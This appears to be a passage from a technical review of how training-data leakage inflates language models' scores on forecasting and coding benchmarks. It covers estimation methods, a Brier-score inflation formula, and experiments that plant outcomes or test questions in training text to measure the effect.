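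Zhang and colleagues' results show that an evaluator can't transfer a finding from one form of question to another. A model whose scores on reasoning questions about a set of papers stay flat across the cutoff may still have memorised the abstracts, and its reasoning scores may not be inflated even if its scores on the abstracts decline. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that flat scores prove a model free of contamination.

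### Other causes of a decline or a flat line

A model's score can fall after the cutoff because the mix of subjects changes, even if its ability stays the same. Suppose a model always scores 80 on cardiology cases and 40 on surgical ones. If surgery makes up a quarter of the earlier cases and half of the later ones, the overall score falls from 70 to 60. LiveMedBench covers 38 specialties, and models perform very differently across them, so its evaluators would need to compare scores within each specialty or give each specialty the same weight in both periods.

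The table lists the main alternatives to leakage as a cause of a decline, and the main reasons a contaminated test might show none.

| Pattern | Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Later items are harder | Test a model whose cutoff precedes all the items, or compare human scores |
| Decline | The subject mix has changed | Compare within subjects, or weight them equally in both periods |
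| Decline | The model's background knowledge is out of date | Supply background without the answers, for old and new items alike |
| Decline | Test inputs or grading have changed | Grade every item the same way and compare the lengths of the inputs |
| Flat line | Later items are easier | Use the same controls as for harder items |
| Flat line | "New" items repeat old ones | Search earlier editions for close matches and remove them |
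| Flat line | The question does not prompt recall | Ask about the same material in its original form |
| Flat line | The assumed cutoff is too early | Leave a gap, or use only items published after the model's release |
| Flat line | Scores are close to zero or 100 | Choose items of medium difficulty |
| Flat line | The sample is too small | Calculate the smallest detectable gap beforehand |

A model with an earlier cutoff is a useful control because the items change in difficulty for it too, but it has read none of them. GPT-4 Turbo was the control for DeepSeek's results on LeetCode. The control must be good enough at the task for its score to change when the difficulty does, and its knowledge must go out of date at about the same rate as the tested model's.

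Human scores don't depend on a training cutoff, but they have other weaknesses. Contest entrants may become more skilled over the years, so their success rate could stay constant even as the problems get harder. People may also have current information that the model lacks, as the Metaculus forecasters did.

Outdated knowledge is the hardest cause of a drop in scores to separate from leakage. It should usually lower scores gradually as items get further past the cutoff, whereas memory of the answers should fade over a shorter period around the cutoff. But a new treatment guideline can suddenly make a model's knowledge outdated, and training text usually contains fewer reports of events from the last few months before the cutoff, which makes the loss of memory look gradual too.

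An error in the cutoff date can hide a real difference. If memory adds 10 points to the score on items the model has read, and half the items counted as new are in its training text, the measured decline is only 5 points. Excluding items dated near the cutoff reduces this error, but it also lengthens the interval between the two groups, so difficulty, subject matter and background knowledge have more time to change.

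## Estimating how far leakage raises a score

Some evaluators must use questions from before a model's training cutoff. They could still correct the model's score if they knew how much leakage had added to it. Zhang and Stadie prove that nobody can calculate that amount from the forecasts and outcomes alone, but they show how to estimate it with outside information.

### Why forecasts and outcomes are not enough

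Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions that resolved before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions that resolved after it. Write *m* for the earlier score. Then

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*,

where *m*₀ is the honest score, which the model would have got from legitimate information alone, and *L* is the improvement due to leakage. If the model's fresher background knowledge made the older questions easier, *m*₀ might be 0.15 and *L* zero. If an honest model would have found both sets equally hard, *m*₀ is 0.20 and *L* is 0.05. If the older questions were harder, *m*₀ might be 0.24 and *L* 0.09. All three accounts fit exactly the same forecasts and outcomes, so no calculation on those data can choose between them.

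Zhang and Stadie also work out the full range of possible values for *L*. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so *L* could be anything from 0 to 1 − *m*, which is 0.85 here. Using more questions would give a more precise estimate of *m* but would not narrow that range. An evaluator could cap *L* at 0.10 by assuming that a model without leakage would do no worse than always answering 50 per cent, but that assumption does not come from the data.

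Zhang and Stadie's test of five leading models shows how much better a model can score on older questions even when it could not have read the outcomes. They took 1,646 questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, archived by ForecastBench, and compared each model's Brier score with that of the crowd's forecast, recorded before the outcome was known. For each model (GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3), they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, then split these into an older and a newer half. Relative to the crowd, four of the models had significantly better Brier scores on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who mistook the dividing date for the cutoff would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorised outcomes.

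The exception was MiniMax-M3, which has the latest cutoff and so the shortest run of questions. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that same run, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They conclude that the original gaps came from recency, which has more time to fade over a longer period. The shorter test is too imprecise to confirm this, since its results are also compatible with gaps of 0.04 or more. The questions or the crowd may also have changed over the longer periods. But if the stated cutoffs are right, leakage did not cause the original gaps.

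Other researchers still read such gaps as leakage. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, treats high scores on questions that opened before the cutoff as its clearest evidence that models with recent cutoffs look better than they are. That may be true, but recency could produce the same result. Pooling several models adds another problem, as *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) found with stock forecasts. One Qwen model produced 23.5 per cent of its pre-cutoff forecasts but only 2.0 per cent of its post-cutoff ones, while the share from the much older GPT-2 rose from 3.4 to 28.8 per cent. Much of the difference between the two pools therefore came from their different mixes of models.

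The same doubt applies when scores stay flat after the cutoff. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) reports that models ranked possible drug targets about as well after their cutoffs as before, and infers that they mostly judged plausibility and relied little on memory. That follows only if the earlier cases were no harder than the later ones.

### The inflation formula

Although the total is hidden, the formula that showed how little a target's rarity may help also shows which questions leakage should inflate most. Its derivation is short. Let *H* be the honest forecast, *Y* the outcome (1 or 0) and *b*₀ = (*H* − *Y*)² the honest Brier score. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the pull of memory towards the known outcome, so that the model's forecast is

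*P* = *H* + *w*(*Y* − *H*).

Memory removes a fraction *w* of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, and a fraction 1 − *w* remains. The Brier score squares that distance, so it falls to (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The improvement is

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀ × *w*(2 − *w*).

An honest forecast of 0.30 for an event that happened scores 0.49. With *w* = 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.65 and scores 0.1225. The gain of 0.3675 is three-quarters of what the model would gain from knowing the answer outright, because halving the forecast's distance from the outcome quarters the squared error. The table gives the gain for three honest forecasts of an event that happened.

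| Honest forecast | Honest score | Gain, *w* = 0.1 | Gain, *w* = 0.5 | Gain, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.171 | 0.677 | 0.9025 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.093 | 0.368 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.01 |

Leakage therefore raises a score most when the outcome was both surprising (large *b*₀) and widely reported (large *w*). A faint memory of a shock (*w* = 0.1) raises the score far more than perfect memory of an outcome everyone expected. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, forecasts tracked share returns more closely where the model claimed to recall the outcome, which is consistent with the link between memory and inflated scores.

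Leaked text can improve a score even if it doesn't state the outcome. Suppose later reports would move an ideal forecaster from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, and that both forecasts are well calibrated. The average Brier score then improves from 0.25 to 0.16. Zhang and Stadie prove that for an ideal forecaster, the improvement always equals the average squared revision, which is 0.3² = 0.09 here. A backtest set in a turbulent period is more exposed to leakage than one set in a quiet period, because later text would change more forecasts.

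Dropping the surprising outcomes would be a mistake, because it would leave the questions on which forecasters did well, and even a model that had not seen the outcomes would score better. Choosing outcomes that few people wrote about reduces *w* without this bias, but *w* has to fall to about 0.05 to remove 90 per cent of the inflation that full recall would cause.

The formula depends on the scoring rule. If a model can solve a coding problem without recall with probability *p*₀, recalling the solution with probability *w* raises its success rate by *w*(1 − *p*₀), so the gain is proportional to *w*. The formula also leaves out false memories. If a false memory increases the 0.30 forecast's distance from the truth by a fifth, moving the forecast to 0.16, the score worsens by 0.22. A true memory of the same strength would improve it by only 0.18.

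### Test answers planted in training text

The best evidence of how much exposure matters comes from experiments that control it. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same English web text. They randomly assigned the questions in several standard tests to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training text of one model in each pair. The other, standard model got no insertions. They removed web pages that matched the inserted material, so the counts are accurate.

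Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the published results for the 8-billion-parameter pair trained on 500 billion tokens. The table shows how much the copies raised accuracy, averaged over four multiple-choice tests and corrected for a small difference between the two models on questions that neither had read.

| Copies in the training text | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, percentage points | 1.1 | 7.5 | 20.7 | 38.0 | 40.3 |

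The gains from 16 or more copies are far too large to be due to chance. The gains from one and four copies are less certain, because the standard model's accuracy varied by up to 5 points between the groups of questions, even though it had read none of them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that scores on mathematics problems with written solutions also rose with the number of copies, as well as with the size of the model, and improved sharply at around 100 copies.

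These counts don't transfer directly to a commercial model. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in a larger body of training text, but that larger models memorised from fewer copies. Commercial models are larger and are trained on more text, so one effect would reduce memorisation and the other would increase it. Timing also mattered, since the finished model had not memorised copies that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

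Memorising some questions did not reliably help the Hubble models with others from the same test. Extra copies of a question sometimes lowered accuracy when the test used a different format from the inserted version. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found more robust recall with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offered four possible values, and the correct one appeared only in a private record identified by a key. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the records for a different half of the tasks, so each answer was in the training data of only one version.

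Reading the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a baseline of about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The gain was almost the same after Singh paraphrased the tasks, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after their structure was changed. Zhang and colleagues removed the post-cutoff decline on coding problems by rewriting the questions, but Singh's results are a reason not to rely on that method. Singh's rewritten tasks depended on the same private association as the originals, just as a rewritten question about a past event keeps the same outcome.

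### Outcomes planted in twin models

The Hubble tests have no dates, so they can't show whether a method can distinguish leakage from recency. To test this, Zhang and Stadie built twin models from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open-weight model. They chose 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026 and that the base model did not already answer correctly with high confidence. Another model wrote news-style documents about the events. One twin trained on documents that stated the outcomes, while the clean twin trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so both gained the same background knowledge.

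Each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. On questions with none, the twins scored almost the same. One document improved the informed twin's Brier score by about 0.01 compared with the clean twin, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Even a single document can therefore improve a score, at least when it is included in a short burst of extra training.

Zhang and Stadie then tested the formula by estimating *w* from how far the informed twin's forecasts had moved towards the outcomes, and using it to predict the inflation for questions of different difficulty. When they divided the questions into fifths by the clean twin's error, inflation at 64 documents rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. The prediction fell within the margin of error in four of the fifths at 16 documents and in three at 64.

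The formula's largest error was in the hardest group, where its prediction was too high. The table shows results at 64 documents, with the questions divided into thirds in two ways. Uncertainty here means how close the crowd's forecast was to 50 per cent before the outcome was known.

| Group | By clean twin's error: observed | Predicted | By crowd's uncertainty: observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
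| Lowest third | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| Middle third | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Highest third | 0.112 | 0.185 | 0.053 | 0.127 |

The predictions use one value of *w* for every question, but the actual pull weakened as the questions got harder. When the questions were divided into fifths, it fell from about 0.5 on the easier questions to 0.16 on the hardest. An evaluator who applies a single *w* to every question will therefore overestimate leakage on the most surprising outcomes. Perhaps a few documents are not enough to overcome a strong expectation of the opposite outcome.

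In the table, inflation rises steeply with the clean twin's error, partly because a nearly correct forecast has little error left to remove. It does not rise with the crowd's uncertainty, which is the only one of the two measures available before the outcome is known. The crowd's uncertainty therefore gives an evaluator little help in avoiding the questions most prone to leakage.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

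Because recency fades gradually, an honest score should change smoothly through the training cutoff, and a sudden drop there suggests leakage. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. To allow for changes in question difficulty, Zhang and Stadie subtract a control model's scores on the same questions:

jump = (target − control, before the cutoff) − (target − control, after it).

Higher scores are better, so a positive jump suggests leakage. The control must have no jump at that date.

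In the twin experiment, simple before-and-after differences within 90 days of the pretend cutoff were 0.052 for the informed twin and 0.012 for the clean one. The clean twin's background knowledge had improved its forecasts on the planted topics without creating a clear jump. The method found the leak at the right date but overstated the leak's size, as the average inflation on the planted questions was only 0.024.

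Much of the excess arose because the answer was no for 83 per cent of the planted questions, and the informed twin learned to lean towards no in general. This barely worsened its score before the cutoff, when about 18 per cent of outcomes were yes, but worsened it by 0.028 afterwards, when 35.5 per cent were. The jump therefore reflected both a better score before the cutoff and a worse one after it. Ordinary training text is more varied, so the effect is probably weaker in commercial models.

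A real jump can also be too small because recent text is scarce, the assumed cutoff is wrong, or events just after the cutoff were predictable. For example, the result of an election held just after the cutoff may already be obvious from the polls, which makes the change more gradual.

The method also measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate it for earlier years, an evaluator has to fit a curve to the scores after the cutoff and extend it backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this for GPT-4o on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. Their estimates of leakage ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points depending on the curve and the period, which is too wide a range to use as a correction.

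#### Jumps on programming problems

The LiveCodeBench results are clearer near the cutoff. There was a jump of 9.0 points in GPT-4o's success rate at its October 2023 cutoff, and one of 9.5 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the five other dates tested. The controls were newer models with cutoffs outside the period.

The GPT-4o result is the stronger of the two. It stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points as Zhang and Stadie varied the period around the cutoff, though it was significant only with at least 160 days on each side. It also held when they compared scores within levels of difficulty, whereas Claude's jump fell to 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval that just included zero.

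Four newer models did not repeat the pattern. GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2 had jumps close to zero, and DeepSeek-V3's jump of 5.1 points was not statistically significant. GPT-5 had a significant jump of −11.9 points. Leakage can't explain a negative jump of that size. The control models had improved more on recent problems than GPT-5 had, which violates the method's assumption. A similar error in the opposite direction could produce a false positive, so the absence of jumps at other dates is an important part of the evidence on GPT-4o.

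#### A jump for GPT-5.5

Zhang and Stadie found one jump on forecasting questions, at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. It was 0.078, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.057 to 0.124. Their controls were forecasts that two earlier models from the same family, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes.

This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of leakage. Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and they came from at most four websites over three months. The interval assumes that each combination of site and month is independent, and with so few combinations it may well be too narrow. Jumps of up to 0.048 also appeared at dates with no cutoff, so the method sometimes finds changes that leakage did not cause. The GPT-5.5 jump is larger than all of these, but it was only 0.034 and not significant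 when models from other companies were the controls. Those controls had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorised some of the same outcomes, which would hide part of the leakage.

Even if the jump of 0.078 is real, it probably overstates how much leakage raised GPT-5.5's score on a typical question, because the jump in the twin experiment was about twice the average inflation.

### Comparing with a matched clean model

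The other estimator uses a control model that has not read any of the outcomes. It compares how much each model's score worsens between an earlier and a later period, which economists call difference-in-differences:

leakage = (target's rise in Brier score) − (control's rise in Brier score).

In an invented example, the target's score worsens from 0.15 in the earlier period to 0.21 in the later one, and the control's worsens from 0.19 to 0.21. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two rises, 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, so the target's corrected score for the earlier period is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. Unlike the jump, this comparison can estimate leakage over the whole earlier period.

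The models need not be equally good, but without leakage their scores would have to change by the same amount. A much weaker control usually fails this condition. It gains less from recent background knowledge, so its score falls less as that knowledge goes out of date, and the method then counts the target's extra drop as leakage. Date-limited models are free of leakage by design, but most are too weak to serve as controls for a leading commercial model.

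Xiao and Cheng (2026) show in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that estimates of leakage's effect can be unreliable when the models being compared are poorly matched. For each of several tests, they compared models released before its publication (clean) with models released after it (exposed). In a set of 69 models, the clean group contained only a few old, weak models. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the estimated effect was +1.72 on a log-odds scale with one way of averaging the questions and −0.78 with another. The estimate became stable only when they chose a test for which the clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

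Zhang and Stadie chose their control before looking at the leakage estimates. They compared candidates' forecasting profiles on recent questions that none could have read, and picked GPT-5, whose September 2024 cutoff came before all the questions. For Qwen3.5, the simple gap between older and newer questions was 0.060, and the comparison with GPT-5 reduced it to 0.020. When they deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimate rose to 0.055. None of the three figures was statistically significant, but they show how much the estimate can depend on the control.

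### What the null results rule out

The table lists the forecasting tests that found no significant leakage. The last column gives the smallest true effect that each test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

| Method | Model | Estimate | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at own cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Jump at own cutoff | Kimi K2.6 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| Jump at own cutoff | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
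| Jump at own cutoff | GPT-5.5 | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| Matched clean model | Qwen3.5 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Matched clean model | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| Matched clean model | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| Matched clean model | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| Matched clean model | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

The informed twin had read planted outcomes for most of its 988 questions, and its average inflation was 0.024. Every figure in the last column is larger than that, so none of these tests could reliably have detected a leak as strong as the one Zhang and Stadie planted. Leakage that would change the ranking of closely matched forecasters could therefore have gone undetected.

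Another weakness of the comparisons with GPT-5 is that they use July 2025 as the dividing date for all five models, whatever their own cutoffs. MiniMax-M3's cutoff is January 2026, and Qwen3.5's developer gives only the year 2026, so both models may have read outcomes from before and after the dividing date. Leakage that raised scores equally in both periods would cancel out. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were also significantly negative, which suggests that the comparison with GPT-5 overcorrected for them.

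Xiao and Cheng had more precise data on a different question, whether contamination changes the ranking of models. They compared 47 public models' accuracy on original and paraphrased questions from four standard tests. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. In that check, the average effect was 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 for models trained only on legitimate practice questions. But the method did not detect contamination in models trained on the paraphrases themselves.

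The rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no public model moved more than three places. Contamination may have raised many scores, but it seems to have raised them by similar amounts. The same can't be assumed of backtests. The four tests were old enough that most of the models could have been trained on them, whereas a dated outcome may fall before one model's cutoff and after another's, which gives the model with the later cutoff an advantage.

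### Correcting scores with deliberately inserted items

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that only a model's developer can use. The developer inserts some test questions into the training text a known number of times, then uses them as examples of what that model has memorised to estimate the probability that it has memorised any other question. The method uses membership scores such as Min-K%++, which are unreliable when the compared texts differ in style or date. Choosing the inserted questions at random avoids this problem.

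They tested three ways of correcting the score. One gives less weight to questions that the model has probably memorised. Another ignores the model's answers and predicts, with the help of a different model, how often it would have been right. The third combines the two. If *c* is the probability that the model memorised a question, *q* the predicted chance that it would otherwise have been right, and *y* its actual result (1 or 0), the question counts as

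*c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *y*.

For example, a correct answer with *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4 counts as 0.52 instead of 1.

The test used the Hubble models because the standard model shows what the true score should be. Each trial used 500 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and 30 per cent of them were contaminated. The table gives the typical error of each corrected score in percentage points. In the last two columns, the contaminated questions had 64 or 256 copies and were all easy or all hard.

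| Correction | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Less weight on memorised questions | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Predicted answers only | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The combined method cut the error from 13.1 points to 1.8 when contamination was heavy and spread at random. With single copies, correction had no real benefit because membership scores barely differed between contaminated and clean questions. When only easy questions were contaminated, every correction made the score less accurate, since the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway.

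This could take the developer little work. Ten inserted questions were enough to calibrate the estimates of memorisation, although predicting how the model would answer without memorisation took several hundred clean questions. Calibration on one test often worked for another, and even inserted Wikipedia passages worked well. This method is far more precise than an outsider's search for a jump in scores, but the developer must cooperate before training begins.

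The idea would be harder to apply to dated outcomes. Wei and colleagues tested exact copies of questions, but news of a recession appears in thousands of differently worded reports, and a membership score for the question would not show whether the model had read them. A developer would need something closer to the twin experiment, such as removing reports of some randomly chosen outcomes from the training text and leaving the others in. The remaining errors were also largest when the contaminated questions were hard, and even the best correction was then typically wrong by 10.5 points. This is a particular problem for backtests, because the hard questions in forecasting are the surprising outcomes, where accuracy matters most.
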